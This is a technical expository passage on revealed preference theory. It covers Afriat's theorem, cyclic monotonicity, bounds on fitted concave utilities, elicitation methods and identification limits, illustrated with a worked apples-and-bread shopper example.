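When the Afriat inequalities have one solution, they have infinitely many, and each gives its own envelope. For apples and bread, φ = (1, 0, 2) and φ = (0, 1, 2) both work with every λ equal to 1. The first puts the week 1 bundle above the week 2 bundle, and the second reverses them. For this reason, Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the constructed function. They show that if every off-diagonal aᵢⱼ is positive, each possible ordering of the observed bundles is produced by some solution. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states that one observed bundle is revealed preferred to another exactly when every locally non-satiated function that rationalises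 the data ranks the first at least as high as the second, so these comparisons are safe. In the apples and bread example, every solution puts x₃ above the other two bundles.

An observer may still need a single function, for instance to feed into a forecast. Krishnamurthy, who uses Afriat's theorem to work out what a radar is optimising from its responses to a drone's manoeuvres, lists four ways to choose a point from the region of solutions:

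- The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region.
- The analytic centre maximises the product of the slacks, the amounts by which the inequalities hold with room to spare.
- The centroid is the average of all the points in the region.
- The maximum-margin solution makes the smallest slack as large as possible.

All four need some limits on the numbers. Multiplying a solution by ten multiplies every slack by ten, so without a fixed scale there is no largest margin, and an unbounded region has no average. For the shopper, we can set φ₁ = 0 and require the λs to add up to 3. If we also count the distance of each λ from zero as a slack, the maximum-margin solution is φ = (0, 0, 2) with every λ equal to 1. Its smallest slack is 1. No other solution does better, because each λ is at least as large as the smallest slack, and three λs that add up to 3 can't all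 exceed 1. The solution φ = (0, 0, 1) has two inequalities with no slack.

The observer can also change the shape of the function. An envelope of planes has flat faces and sharp creases, so at some prices many bundles tie for best. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that if the data satisfy SARP, subtracting a small, suitably chosen curved term from each plane gives a strictly concave function, which has exactly one best bundle in every budget. If the shopper also never buys the same bundle at two different price lists, some strictly concave function without creases fits too. Buying the same bundle of apples and bread after their relative price has changed forces a crease at that bundle, because without one the gradient there would have to point in two directions at once.

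The observer's choice of solution can affect predictions. Suppose the shopper has to choose between four apples with one loaf and two apples with two loaves. Under φ = (0, 0, 1), the first bundle has utility 0 and the second −1, so the shopper should take the first. Under the maximum-margin solution, both have utility 0, so the shopper could take either.

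## Fitting a concave function to observed points and gradients

Afriat's construction needs two numbers for each observation, a utility φᵢ and a multiplier λᵢ, because prices give only the direction of the gradient. If the observer also knows the gradient's length, only the utilities remain unknown. The data must then pass a stricter test than GARP, and the differences between the fitted utilities become meaningful.

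### Prices as gradients

A shopper with quasilinear utility who buys bundle x at prices p gets v(x) − p·x, the value of the bundle minus the money paid for it. With no fixed budget, the shopper keeps buying each good until one more unit is worth exactly its price. If v is smooth and concave and the shopper buys some of every good, then ∇v(xᵢ) = pᵢ, with no multiplier. The assumption suits people whose purchases are small compared with their income, and firms that measure profit in money. It also measures v in money, so doubling v changes the shopper's choices, although adding a constant to it does not.

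*First-Order Convex Fitting and Its Application to Economics and Optimization* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2022) studies first-order convex fitting, the problem of finding a convex function whose gradient at each given point xᵢ is a given vector pᵢ. Reversing the signs turns each of the paper's results into one about concave functions. If a concave function has a kink at xᵢ, it has no single gradient there, and pᵢ need only be a supergradient, the slope of some plane that touches the function at xᵢ and is nowhere below it.

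### Cyclic monotonicity

The test of Dawkins and colleagues reassigns the observed bundles among the weeks and totals their cost at the new weeks' prices. For a concave v, the data are permutation stable if no reassignment lowers the total cost. In the three weeks of apples and bread, the shopper spent 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. The five other assignments would have cost 20, 20, 23, 23 and 24, so the data pass.

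A quasilinear shopper must pass the test. Each week, the chosen bundle's value minus its cost is at least as high for the shopper as the value minus cost of the bundle we reassign to that week. If we add these comparisons over all the weeks, the values cancel because every bundle appears once on each side. The actual total cost therefore can't exceed the total cost after reassignment.

GARP is weaker than the condition for quasilinear utility. Suppose a shopper bought four apples and four loaves in the first week, when each item cost 1, and two of each in the second week, when each item cost 0.25. These purchases satisfy GARP, and the shopper may have bought less in the second week because there was less money to spend. But no quasilinear utility function fits them, because the bundles cost 8 + 1 = 9 in total and would have cost 4 + 2 = 6 if swapped between the weeks.

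The mathematician Tyrrell Rockafellar found the general condition in 1966 and called it cyclic monotonicity. For a finite list of observations, with aᵢⱼ = pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) as before, his theorem states that a concave function with supergradient pᵢ at every xᵢ exists exactly when

aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + … + aₘᵢ ≥ 0 for every cycle of observations.

This rules out every cycle with a negative total, including those with some positive steps, which GARP allows.

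Permutation stability and Rockafellar's condition are equivalent on finite data, though Dawkins and colleagues consider permutation stability simpler and more intuitive. Any permutation splits into separate cycles. For example, the permutation that reorders five weeks as (2, 1, 5, 3, 4) consists of the cycles 1 → 2 → 1 and 3 → 5 → 4 → 3. The extra cost of a reassignment is the sum of its cycles' totals, so if no cycle has a negative total, no reassignment saves money. Conversely, each cycle is itself a reassignment that leaves the other weeks unchanged, so if no reassignment saves money, no cycle has a negative total.

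With a single good, comparing observations in pairs is enough, and the condition is that the shopper never buys more at a higher price. With several goods, longer cycles must also be checked. The person who bought a kilo of apples, then pears, then plums paid 2 each time. Swapping any two purchases would have left the total unchanged, so every pair passes, but rotating all three by one week would have cut the total from 6 to 3, so the three observations together fail.

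### Finding the utilities by shortest paths

With every λ equal to 1, the Afriat inequalities become φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + aᵢⱼ. We can solve them by treating the observations as points in a network and aᵢⱼ as the length, possibly negative, of a one-way link from i to j. We set φ to 0 at a chosen starting point and let every other φⱼ be the length of the shortest route from there to j. The inequalities hold because the shortest route to i, followed by the link from i to j, is one of the possible routes to j. Shortest routes exist unless some round trip has negative length, in which case repeating it would shorten a route without limit. Cyclic monotonicity rules out such round trips, so the method also proves the harder half of Rockafellar's theorem for finite data.

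For apples and bread, starting from week 3 gives the familiar solution φ = (−1, −1, 0). Starting from week 1, the shortest path to week 3 has length 3. The direct path to week 2 also has length 3, but the path through week 3 has length 3 − 1 = 2, so φ = (0, 2, 3). In either case, the fitted function is Afriat's minimum of planes with every λ equal to 1. A convex fit uses the maximum of the planes instead.

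Dawkins and colleagues instead solve the inequalities by linear programming, with T unknowns for T observations and on the order of T² constraints. They show that a solution exists by interpreting the dual problem as a flow and splitting it into cycles, much as Fostel and colleagues did for Afriat's theorem. They also say that an algorithm based on Rockafellar's proof would need on the order of T! steps, which is true if it lists every chain of observations one by one. But Rockafellar's construction uses only the chain with the smallest sum to each point, and standard shortest-path algorithms can find these chains, and detect any negative cycle, in about T³ steps.

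### The highest and the lowest fit

Suppose the observer knows the utility function's values as well as its gradients. The true function is u(x) = √x for a single good, and the observer sees it at x = 1, 4 and 9, where its values are 1, 2 and 3 and its slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6.

A concave function with these values and slopes can't rise above any of the three tangent lines. Their lower envelope is itself concave and matches the data, so it is the highest concave fit. A concave function also can't fall below the straight line between two of its points, so the lowest concave fit between 1 and 9 joins the observed points with straight lines. This is the upper edge of their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. It also matches the observed slopes. At x = 4, for example, its slope drops from 1/3 to 1/5, and the observed slope of 1/4 is between the two.

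| x | Lowest fit | √x | Highest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.414 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.449 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 4.167 |

The last row is different because x = 16 is outside the observed range. The highest fit still gives an upper bound there, but the lower bound of 3 comes from assuming that more is never worse. Below x = 1, even that assumption gives no lower bound. With several goods, the hull's value at a bundle is the largest weighted average of observed utilities over all mixtures of observed bundles that produce it. In high dimensions, most new bundles aren't mixtures of observed ones, so the hull gives no lower bound for them.

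Purchases don't reveal utility values, though, and without them the range widens. The tangent at 1 implies that u(4) is at most u(1) + 3 × 1/2, and the tangent at 4 implies that u(1) is at most u(4) − 3 × 1/4. So u(4) − u(1) could be anything from 0.75 to 1.5, while the true value is 1. Observing a gradient between two points narrows the range. For example, the slopes at 1 and 9 alone put u(9) − u(1) between 1.333 and 4, and adding the slope at 4 puts it between 1.583 and 2.75.

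The same calculation applies to the apples and bread if we suppose that the shopper was quasilinear and happened to spend 6 each week. The shortest route from week 1 to week 2 has length 2, and so does the shortest route back, so the value of one apple and four loaves minus the value of four apples and one loaf can be anything in [−2, 2]. The solutions φ = (0, 2, 3) and φ = (2, 0, 3) reach the two ends of this range. The shopper might pay as much as 2, a third of a week's spending, to exchange the first bundle for the second, or as much as 2 for the reverse exchange. The purchases bound the relative value of three apples and three loaves more tightly, since that bundle is worth between 1 and 3 more than either of the others.

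The kinks also distort demand predictions made from these fits. In the √x example, a quasilinear shopper facing a price of 0.3 would buy about 2.78 units. The highest fit predicts 2, as it does at every price between 0.25 and 0.5, because its slope falls from 1/2 to 1/4 at that quantity. The lowest fit predicts 4. The data imply only that the shopper would buy between 1 and 4 units.

### How many gradients it takes

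Dawkins and colleagues ask how many observations the observer needs before the fitted function predicts well at new points. They assume that the points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they judge the fit by its gradients because adding a constant to the function doesn't change them. They cite a 2006 result by Beigman and Vohra that no finite number of observations guarantees a good fit if the observer assumes only that the function is concave.

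They do have guarantees for two narrower classes of functions. One is separable functions, in which each good adds its own value regardless of the others. For these functions, the number of observations needed grows polynomially with the number of goods and, ignoring logarithmic factors, as 1/ε², where ε is the error the observer will tolerate.

The other class consists of functions made of k flat pieces. For these, the number of observations is on the order of

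(k³/ε²)(ln k + ln(1/δ))

where ε is now the share of new points at which the fitted gradient may be wrong, and δ is the accepted risk of missing that target. If the observer also sees values, k/ε replaces k³/ε². With five pieces and an ε of 0.1, the factor falls from 12,500 to 50. One gradient from each piece is not enough, because the observer must also find the creases where the pieces meet, and values help to locate them. Someone who watches a shopper has only the gradients, and so faces the larger number.

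The fitting method was tested on a different task, minimising a known convex function. The algorithm fits a maximum of planes to the gradients seen so far, moves to the lowest point of the fit, observes the gradient there and repeats. Among the possible intercepts, it picks those that leave the widest margin. On a logistic regression with 581,012 records, in the setting with the heaviest penalty on large coefficients, it took 4,634 seconds on average and reached an objective value of 0.00136. A method based on quadratic approximations reached 0.00003 but took 67,052 seconds, and three versions of gradient descent did not finish within 24 hours. A fit that is good enough to find a minimum may still be a poor estimate of the function elsewhere, so these runs are weak evidence of how well the method would recover a shopper's utility.

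### Envelopes that choose the next question

An observer who can ask questions can choose ones that yield informative data. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, choose each question using the gap between the highest and lowest possible utilities. They assume that the subject maximises expected utility over amounts of money, scaled so that the worst amount is 0 and the best is 1. The utility function u is increasing and concave, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and its slope never exceeds a known limit L.

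Each question offers a choice between a sure amount r and a lottery that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is p, so a subject who takes the sure amount reveals that u(r) ≥ p, and one who takes the lottery reveals that u(r) ≤ p. The method computes the lowest and highest utility still possible at every amount and sets r where the gap between them is widest. It sets p at the middle of that gap, so either answer halves the gap at r.

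With L = 10, concavity keeps u(r) at or above r before the first question, and the slope limit keeps it at or below 10r until that bound reaches 1. The gap is widest at r = 0.1, where u could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the first lottery has p = 0.55. If the subject prefers the sure 0.1, the gap is still widest there, from 0.55 to 1, and the next lottery has p = 0.775. An older method, random utility split, picks r at random. It might start at r = 0.7, where u is already known to be at least 0.7, so the answer would reveal much less.

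The lowest possible utility is again concave and made up of straight lines between the amounts already asked about. The highest possible utility may not be concave, because the observer now has only a range of values at each amount, and different functions may reach the top of the range at different amounts. Chen and colleagues show that the highest utility has at most two straight pieces between neighbouring amounts, so the widest gap between the highest and lowest utilities is at one of a few points that linear programs can find. If the questions stop early, they report the average of the lowest function and the possible function with the largest area beneath it.

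They prove that the gap shrinks to zero everywhere, with an error below 40L·log₂(m)/m after m − 1 questions. For L = 10 this guarantee is very weak, because the error can never exceed 1 and the bound doesn't fall below 1 until about 4,900 questions. The method does far better in simulations. With a simulated subject whose utility was an exponential curve, it narrowed the possibilities faster over 50 questions than random utility split, a variant of it and a method based on cutting polyhedra. The variant's first 21 questions did not lower the largest function still possible, mostly because they concerned amounts at which that function was already flat. Because of the extra planning, generating 40 questions took 250 seconds, compared with 4 for random utility split, though the polyhedral method took between 1,059 and 6,470.

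All of this assumes that the subject never makes a mistake. One wrong answer can exclude the true function, and later questions then only distinguish among incorrect functions.

### Utility that is not concave

Chen and colleagues also drop the concavity assumption and keep only the slope limit. The bounds then consist of flat stretches and stretches of slope L, and they start much further apart. With L = 10, the utility of any amount between 0.1 and 0.9 could at first be anything from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues also treat S-shaped functions, which are convex for losses and concave for gains, but the observer must know in advance the amount at which losses turn into gains.

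A milder way to relax concavity is to require only quasi-concavity, which means that the function represents a convex preference. In *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022) fit such functions to comparisons between pairs of options, each of which may have several uncertain attributes. They look for the lowest function that fits, so that decisions based on it are cautious.

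If u is only quasi-concave, we can no longer use its tangent planes as upper bounds. The options better than x still form a convex set, so we can draw a straight boundary through x with all of them on one side. Every option on the other side is at most as good as x, but the boundary doesn't limit how high u can be on the side with the better options.

The fitting problem also becomes harder, because an average of two quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave. The square of the number of apples and the square of the number of loaves are each quasi-concave, but their average represents the shopper who dislikes mixing. A solver therefore can't treat the possible functions as one convex set. Wu and colleagues first find the utilities of the options that appear in the comparisons, using an algorithm that sorts the options and solves a sequence of linear programs. They then use these utilities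 to calculate the utility of any new option, which takes less computation. They applied the method to a portfolio problem and a capital allocation problem, and report that it scales well as the number of attributes grows.

They also show how an ordinary formula can rank options incorrectly. In an invented example with nine features of mobile phones, the customer's true quasi-concave function gives one phone 1.980 and another 1.970. A fitted power function gives them 1.723 and 1.724, which ranks the wrong phone first.

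Lahaie, in *Kernel Methods for Revealed Preference Analysis*, avoids concavity by changing the coordinates. He starts with shoppers who face nonlinear prices, such as bulk discounts. An envelope built from the price functions takes its shape from the seller's tariff, which may be unrelated to the shopper's tastes, and the observer may not know what most bundles would have cost. Lahaie's methods need only the chosen bundles and the cost of each one at each observation's prices.

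Each bundle can be described by a longer list of features, such as all products of up to d quantities. For two goods with quantities q and r, and d = 2, the features are a constant, q, r, q², qr and r². A function that is linear in these features can represent a shopper who dislikes mixing the two goods. With 20 goods and d = 5 there are 53,130 features, but a shortcut called a kernel computes the comparisons between bundles without listing the features.

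One of his methods fits a linear function of the features and the other a concave one. For the concave fit, a solver finds a plane in feature space for each observation. Each plane may rise from the chosen bundle to any other observed bundle by at most a multiple of their price difference, and no observed bundle's utility may lie above any plane. The estimate is the minimum of the planes. Both methods allow small violations at a penalty, and both penalise steepness, which biases the estimate towards indifference between all bundles.

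Lahaie tested them on simulated buyers with 20 goods and 200 relevant bundles. Each method saw 50 choices, which covered 28 different bundles on average, and had to rank the bundles it had not seen. These are the rank correlations with the true utilities when prices were strongly nonlinear, for four kinds of simulated buyer:

| Buyers | Linear, d = 1 | Concave, d = 1 | Linear, d = 9 | Concave, d = 9 |
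|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Regions | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Scheduling | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Paths | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In the cases he plots, both methods beat the envelope of full price functions once d was at least 5, with one exception at the most nonlinear prices. This is surprising because the envelope had more information and rationalised the data exactly. All the methods gave poor results for the buyers in the last row. Higher values of d sometimes led to overfitting, and the fitted function is not guaranteed to rise with quantity away from the observed bundles. Computing time also limits how many observations the methods can handle. With 50 observations, the linear fit took 221 seconds and the concave fit took 22, because for n observations the linear fit's main table has on the order of n⁴ entries and the concave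 fit's has on the order of n³.

### Smooth fits with a neural network

An observer who wants smooth predictions can choose a family of smooth functions and tune its parameters. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) does this with the algorithm PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning). Its input is ordinary budget data, which consists of bundles, prices and total spending.

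For each purchase, PEARL uses its current estimate of the utility function to search for the cheapest bundle that is at least as good as the one the shopper bought. The loss is the amount the shopper apparently overspent. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss, and repeats.

The shopper in the earlier example bought six apples and three loaves at prices 1 and 2, spending 12 in total. If the guessed utility function is apples plus loaves, the bundle has a utility of 9. Nine apples would give the same utility at a cost of 9, so the loss is 3. If the guess is the square root of apples times loaves, no cheaper bundle is as good, so the loss is 0. A constant function rationalises any data, but its loss is the whole 12 because it rates buying nothing as highly as any bundle.

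When the observer doesn't know the utility function's formula, Grześkiewicz uses an input-concave neural network. Its structure and activation functions guarantee that the output is increasing and concave in the quantities, but it can still represent substitutes and complements. In simulations without noise, PEARL recovered the true parameters when it had the right formula, and it predicted demand almost without error when it used the network. When purchases were noisy, it also beat machine-learning methods at predicting demand, including when a hidden shock moved prices and demand together.

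The network is concave by construction, so it can't represent a shopper who dislikes mixing goods, no matter how many purchases it is trained on. Smoothness is also an assumption. In the √x example, a smooth curve might well predict a quantity nearer to 2.78 than either extreme fit does, but the data can't confirm this, because every concave function that lies between the two extremes and passes through the observed values fits equally well. PEARL also treats departures from the best bundle as temporary shocks to a fixed taste, so if a shopper's tastes have changed, it will fit a single function to choices from before and after the change.

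### Noisy gradients at points the observer does not choose

Errors in the gradients can easily make an exact fit of planes impossible. If the observer of √x misreads the slope at 4 as 0.55 instead of 0.25, the misread slope exceeds the slope of 0.5 at 1. The sum around the cycle between the two points is then 1.5 − 1.65 = −0.15, so no concave function fits.

Krishnamurthy describes an estimator that tolerates noise and doesn't need concavity. The agents are learning programs that try to maximise a reward R(θ) by taking small uphill steps from random starting points. The steps are noisy because the programs can only estimate the slope. The observer sees each program's successive positions and gets a noisy gradient from the difference between them, but can't request gradients at other points.

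The method keeps a moving point α of its own and updates it each time a program takes a step. In one version,

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + μ · K(θₖ, αₖ) · β/(2π(αₖ)) · gₖ + √μ · nₖ

where gₖ is the gradient observed at θₖ, nₖ is random noise that the observer adds, and μ is a small step size. The kernel K is a weight that is large when θₖ is close to α and almost zero otherwise, so that α responds only to gradients from nearby. Dividing by π, the density of the programs' starting points, stops popular regions from counting too much. The number β is the ratio of the programs' step size to the observer's.

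The added noise keeps α from settling at a nearby peak, so α moves everywhere but spends more time where R is high. This process is known as Langevin dynamics, and in the long run the share of time α spends near a point is proportional to exp(βR). The observer therefore records how much time α spends in each region and takes the logarithm. If α spends 7.4 times as long in one region as in another of the same size, βR is higher there by about 2 (ln 7.4). The observer usually doesn't know the programs' step size, and so learns R only up to an additive constant and a positive scale.

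Since each gradient moves α only slightly, errors tend to average out. The observer's step size also stays constant, which lets the estimate follow a reward that changes over time. The method is slow, though. In a problem with many dimensions, α is almost never close to any θₖ, so the kernel is nearly always close to zero and α hardly responds to the gradients. Krishnamurthy gives the example of a logistic regression with 124 dimensions. To address this, he collects a pool of gradients at each step and averages them, giving more weight to those nearest to α. This version doesn't require knowing π either.

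Krishnamurthy's proofs apply in the limit as the steps shrink and the kernels narrow. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) adds guarantees for a finite number of observed gradients. The method is still much better suited to data on thousands of small steps by a learning program than to records of 52 shopping trips.

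## Why finite choices leave many utility functions open

The shopper who bought four apples and one loaf at prices (1, 2), one apple and four loaves at (2, 1), and three of each at (1, 1) passes Afriat's test, so infinitely many utility functions fit these purchases. The functions consistent with the data and the stated assumptions make up what economists call the identified set. Some functions in this shopper's identified set differ only in scale. Others differ in how they rank two of the purchased bundles, how they rank bundles the shopper never bought, or whether they imply that the shopper likes mixtures. More purchases would resolve only some of these differences.

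### Rescaling and reordering

If a utility function U fits the observed purchases, so does any increasing transformation of U, such as 10U or e^U, and no number of further purchases can distinguish between them. Similarly, potential shaping changes a reward function without changing the optimal behaviour.

Other functions in the set disagree about the ranking itself. With every λ equal to 1, these three lists of utility levels all satisfy the Afriat inequalities:

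| φ | Utility of (4, 1) | Utility of (1, 4) | Utility of (3, 3) | Ranking of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | equal |
| (0, −1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | (4, 1) is better |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 4) is better |

If we keep every λ at 1 and fix φ₃ at 1, the inequalities only require φ₁ and φ₂ to each be between −2 and 0, so the solutions fill a square. In one half of the square, (4, 1) has higher utility than (1, 4). It has lower utility in the other half, and the two are equal on the diagonal.

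The purchases don't determine which bundle ranks higher because the shopper couldn't afford either one when buying the other, and no chain of purchases links the two. One more observation could help here. Suppose the shopper buys (4, 1) again at prices (1.5, 1), paying 7 when (1, 4) would have cost 5.5. Then every utility function that still fits the purchases ranks (4, 1) higher.

Averaging the candidates does not avoid the choice between them, because the average depends on their arbitrary scales. The average of (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) makes the first two bundles equal. If we first multiply the second list by ten, which changes none of its rankings, the average ranks (1, 4) above the other. Krishnamurthy argues that because utility is ordinal, a point estimate such as a least-squares fit is not useful, and that the observer should estimate a set of functions and base predictions on that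 set.

### Agreement at three points only

Fixing φ and λ does not fix the function. Krishnamurthy mistakenly assumes that it does in a remark on Afriat's theorem. He states that if a function's values and gradients at the observed bundles satisfy the Afriat inequalities, then the function rationalises the data and coincides with the lower envelope, but neither conclusion follows.

Let U be the envelope for φ = (0, 0, 1), which for q apples and r loaves is the smallest of q + 2r − 6, 2q + r − 6 and q + r − 5. Now define

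V(q, r) = U(q, r) − d(q, r)/2

where d is the distance to the nearest of the three observed bundles, measured as the difference in apples plus the difference in loaves. V equals U at the three bundles and is lower everywhere else. It still rationalises the purchases, because no bundle that the shopper could afford has gained utility and the chosen bundles have lost none. It is also strictly increasing, since an extra apple or loaf raises U by at least 1 and d by at most 1.

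The two functions imply different choices. At the mixture of 2.5 apples and 2.5 loaves, U is 0, the same as at (4, 1), while V is −0.5. A shopper with utility V would therefore choose (4, 1) over the mixture, while one with utility U wouldn't care which they got.

A function can have the right values at the observed bundles and still fail to rationalise the data. For example, an increasing function could have the envelope's values and suitable slopes at all three bundles, yet assign 0.5 to two apples and two loaves. The shopper could have bought that bundle for exactly 6 in week 1 but chose (4, 1), which has a utility of 0.

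### What the purchases imply about other bundles

Varian showed how to compare bundles that the shopper never bought. For any bundle x, his method uses the observed purchases to find which bundles must be better than x, which must be worse, and which could be either.

A bundle of two apples and one and a half loaves, or (2, 1.5), would have cost 5, 5.5 and 3.5 in the three weeks. This is always less than the 6 the shopper spent, so all three purchased bundles are better. Varian's method then finds the prices at which the shopper might buy (2, 1.5) without violating GARP. An apple must cost more than a quarter of the price of a loaf and less than two and a half times that price. If an apple cost 1 and a loaf cost 5, for example, (2, 1.5) would cost 9.5 and (4, 1) only 9, so a shopper who bought (2, 1.5) would be passing up a cheaper bundle that is known to be better.

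A bundle is certainly worse than (2, 1.5) if buying (2, 1.5) would reveal that the shopper prefers it to that bundle, whichever permitted prices the shopper faces. A bundle is certainly better if buying that bundle would reveal that the shopper prefers it to (2, 1.5), again at whichever prices are permitted.

| Bundle | Compared with (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|
| (3, 1.3) | certainly better |
| (2.2, 0.5) | certainly worse |
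| (3, 1) | undecided |

The first result follows from concavity. The bundle (3, 1.25) is halfway between (2, 1.5) and the better bundle (4, 1), so a concave function can't rank it below (2, 1.5), and (3, 1.3) contains slightly more bread. The second bundle is cheaper than (2, 1.5) at every permitted price. The third bundle, (3, 1), could rank above or below (2, 1.5). The envelope U gives (3, 1) a value of −1 and (2, 1.5) a value of −1.5, but at prices (1, 3) the shopper could choose (2, 1.5) for 6.5 over (3, 1) for 6 without contradicting any earlier purchase.

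Quah and Tang extend the idea to choices from menus of any shape. To find out whether every convex preference that fits the data ranks x at least as high as y, they add the assumption that y is strictly better than x and repeat their convexity test. If the data fail the test, every such preference ranks x at least as high as y. If the data pass, at least one ranks y higher.

### Forecasting a purchase

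We can forecast choices with the same reasoning. Suppose both prices are 1 and the shopper has 5 to spend. The bundles (4, 1) and (1, 4) each cost 5, so whatever the shopper buys must be at least as good as both. If the shopper bought 4.5 apples and half a loaf, that bundle would have to be at least as good as (4, 1). But it would have cost only 5.5 in week 1, when the shopper spent 6 on (4, 1), so (4, 1) is strictly better. The same contradiction arises for any purchase with more than four apples or, by symmetry, more than four loaves. The choices consistent with GARP are those from (4, 1) to (1, 4), which make up 60% of the budget line.

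The forecast depends heavily on the budget:

| Money to spend at prices (1, 1) | Apples the shopper might buy | Share of the budget line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 60% |
| 5.5 | more than 0.5, less than 5 | 82% |
| 6 | more than 0, less than 6 | all but the two ends |

With 4 to spend, the shopper can't afford any of the observed bundles, so the new purchase can't contradict the old ones. The last row repeats week 3 exactly, when the shopper chose three of each. GARP still allows almost any choice the second time, because the shopper may like several bundles on the budget line equally. If the observer assumes that each budget has only one best bundle, the forecast for a budget of 6 becomes exactly (3, 3), but the forecast for a budget of 5 does not change.

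### Curvature that purchases can't test

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016) point out in *Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences* that Varian's bounds rely on an unstated assumption that, for every bundle, there are prices at which the agent would buy it. This is true if preferences are convex. But there are some bundles that an agent who dislikes mixtures would not buy at any prices, and Varian's method can rank those bundles incorrectly.

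In one example, an investor with wealth of 1 buys two assets. The first pays 1 per unit if one of two equally likely events happens, and the second pays 1 per unit if the other happens. At prices (0.45, 0.425) the investor buys (0.124, 2.222), and at prices (0.25, 0.4) the investor buys (3.85, 0.094). The observer wants to predict whether the investor would choose A = (0.39, 1.806) or the safe portfolio B = (1.39, 1.39).

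Every concave utility function that fits the two purchases ranks B above A. The investor could have afforded A when buying (3.85, 0.094), so that portfolio must be better than A. A mixture of 71% A and 29% of that portfolio is about (1.39, 1.31), and convexity makes it at least as good as A. B pays more than the mixture, so B must be better than A. But the investor's true utility is the square root of the larger payoff plus a quarter of the square root of the smaller one, which is not concave. It also fits both purchases, but gives A 1.500 and B 1.474. An observer who used Varian's bounds would therefore be certain that the investor would choose B over A, and would be wrong.

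Halevy and colleagues propose looser bounds that assume only monotonicity. These bounds rank x above y only if a chain of steps links them, where each step is either an observed revealed preference or a move to a bundle with less of everything. They correctly leave A and B undecided. They also leave (3, 1.3) and (2, 1.5) undecided in the apples-and-bread example. Local non-satiation alone would be too weak for such bounds, because it guarantees that a better bundle exists nearby but doesn't specify in which direction.

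The 60% forecast doesn't have this weakness, because a purchase from a budget line has to satisfy GARP together with the earlier purchases whether or not the shopper likes mixtures. The risk comes from using purchases to predict other kinds of decision, such as a choice between two given bundles.

Choices between pairs can also test convexity, which purchases from straight budget lines can't. Quah and Tang did this with data on 103 people who each made 37 choices between two lotteries. They first required only that preferences favour lotteries that shift probability towards larger prizes. Some such preference fitted the choices of 100 people, and a convex one fitted the same 100. When they also required risk aversion and allowed themselves to ignore one choice per person, some preference fitted 46 people, but a convex one fitted only 34. So whether convexity made a difference depended on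 what else they assumed.

Curvature also affects estimates of how much a bundle is worth. Suppose a shopper with quasilinear utility buys one unit of a good on Monday and three on Tuesday, at a price of 1 per unit on both days. The second and third units must together be worth exactly 2. If value is concave, the third unit is worth at most as much as the second, so it is worth at most 1. Without concavity, the second unit could be worth almost nothing and the third almost 2. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives a one-good example with the same two limits.

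### Infinitely many purchases

Perhaps many utility functions remain possible only because the observer has seen three purchases. We can test this by supposing that the observer has seen the shopper's choice at every price and income.

Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proves that a dataset, finite or infinite, satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function rationalises it, and that this function can always be chosen to be strictly increasing and quasi-concave. Any violation of GARP is a finite cycle, so if a complete demand function doesn't come from maximising utility, a finite number of choices is enough to show it.

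Reny's construction for finite data has no multipliers. Reny starts with a bundle and finds a purchase made when the shopper could have afforded it. He records what the shopper would have saved by buying the first bundle as a negative number, then repeats the process from the bundle the shopper bought instead. The utility of the starting bundle is the lowest total that any such chain can reach. For the three weeks of apples and bread, (3, 3) gets 0. The other two bundles get −1 each, because either would have saved the shopper 1 in week 3. Some bundles, such as four apples and four loaves, were never affordable, so no chain starts from them. Reny gives these bundles the values of an arbitrary increasing, quasi-concave function between 0 and 1. Their ranking against one another is constrained only by the assumptions that more is better and that a mixture of bundles is no worse than the worst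 bundle in it.

For infinite data, Reny takes a limit over all the finite parts, and the result may lose some properties that Afriat's envelope always has. In one of his examples, the shopper buys one loaf when the prices of apples and bread are (1, 2). An apple would have been cheaper, so the loaf must be better than an apple. But the shopper also buys one apple at prices (1/2, 1), (2/3, 1), (3/4, 1) and so on. Any amount of bread short of a full loaf is cheaper than the apple at some of these prices, so it must be worse than the apple. Utility therefore has to jump at a full loaf, so no continuous utility function fits all the data, although one fits any finite part of it.

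In another example, a shopper's utility from a units of the first good and b of the second is b + √(a + b²). The indifference curves are straight lines that aren't parallel, since the line for utility c, a + 2cb = c², gets flatter as c grows. No concave function ranks bundles in this way, so an observer who saw every purchase would know that the shopper's utility wasn't concave. Infinitely many purchases from straight budget lines still can't refute the weaker property of convex preferences, since Reny's function is always quasi-concave.

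Observed choices do not always identify the preference either. For the shopper who dislikes mixing foods, even complete data could not rule out a utility equal to the number of apples plus the number of loaves. Reny notes that many convex preferences may fit the same data, including some that no utility function can represent, and that his theorem guarantees only that at least one of them has a utility function. Chambers and colleagues study when estimates converge to the true preference as the number of choices grows.

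### Gradients everywhere, and directions everywhere

Infinite data determine a concave utility function up to a constant if they include the lengths of the gradients, because Rockafellar's theorem says that two concave functions with the same supergradients at every point differ only by a constant. If u(x) = √x, the slopes at 1, 4 and 9 show only that u(9) − u(1) is between 1.583 and 2.75. An observer who knows the slope at every point from 1 to 9 can integrate it to get exactly 2.

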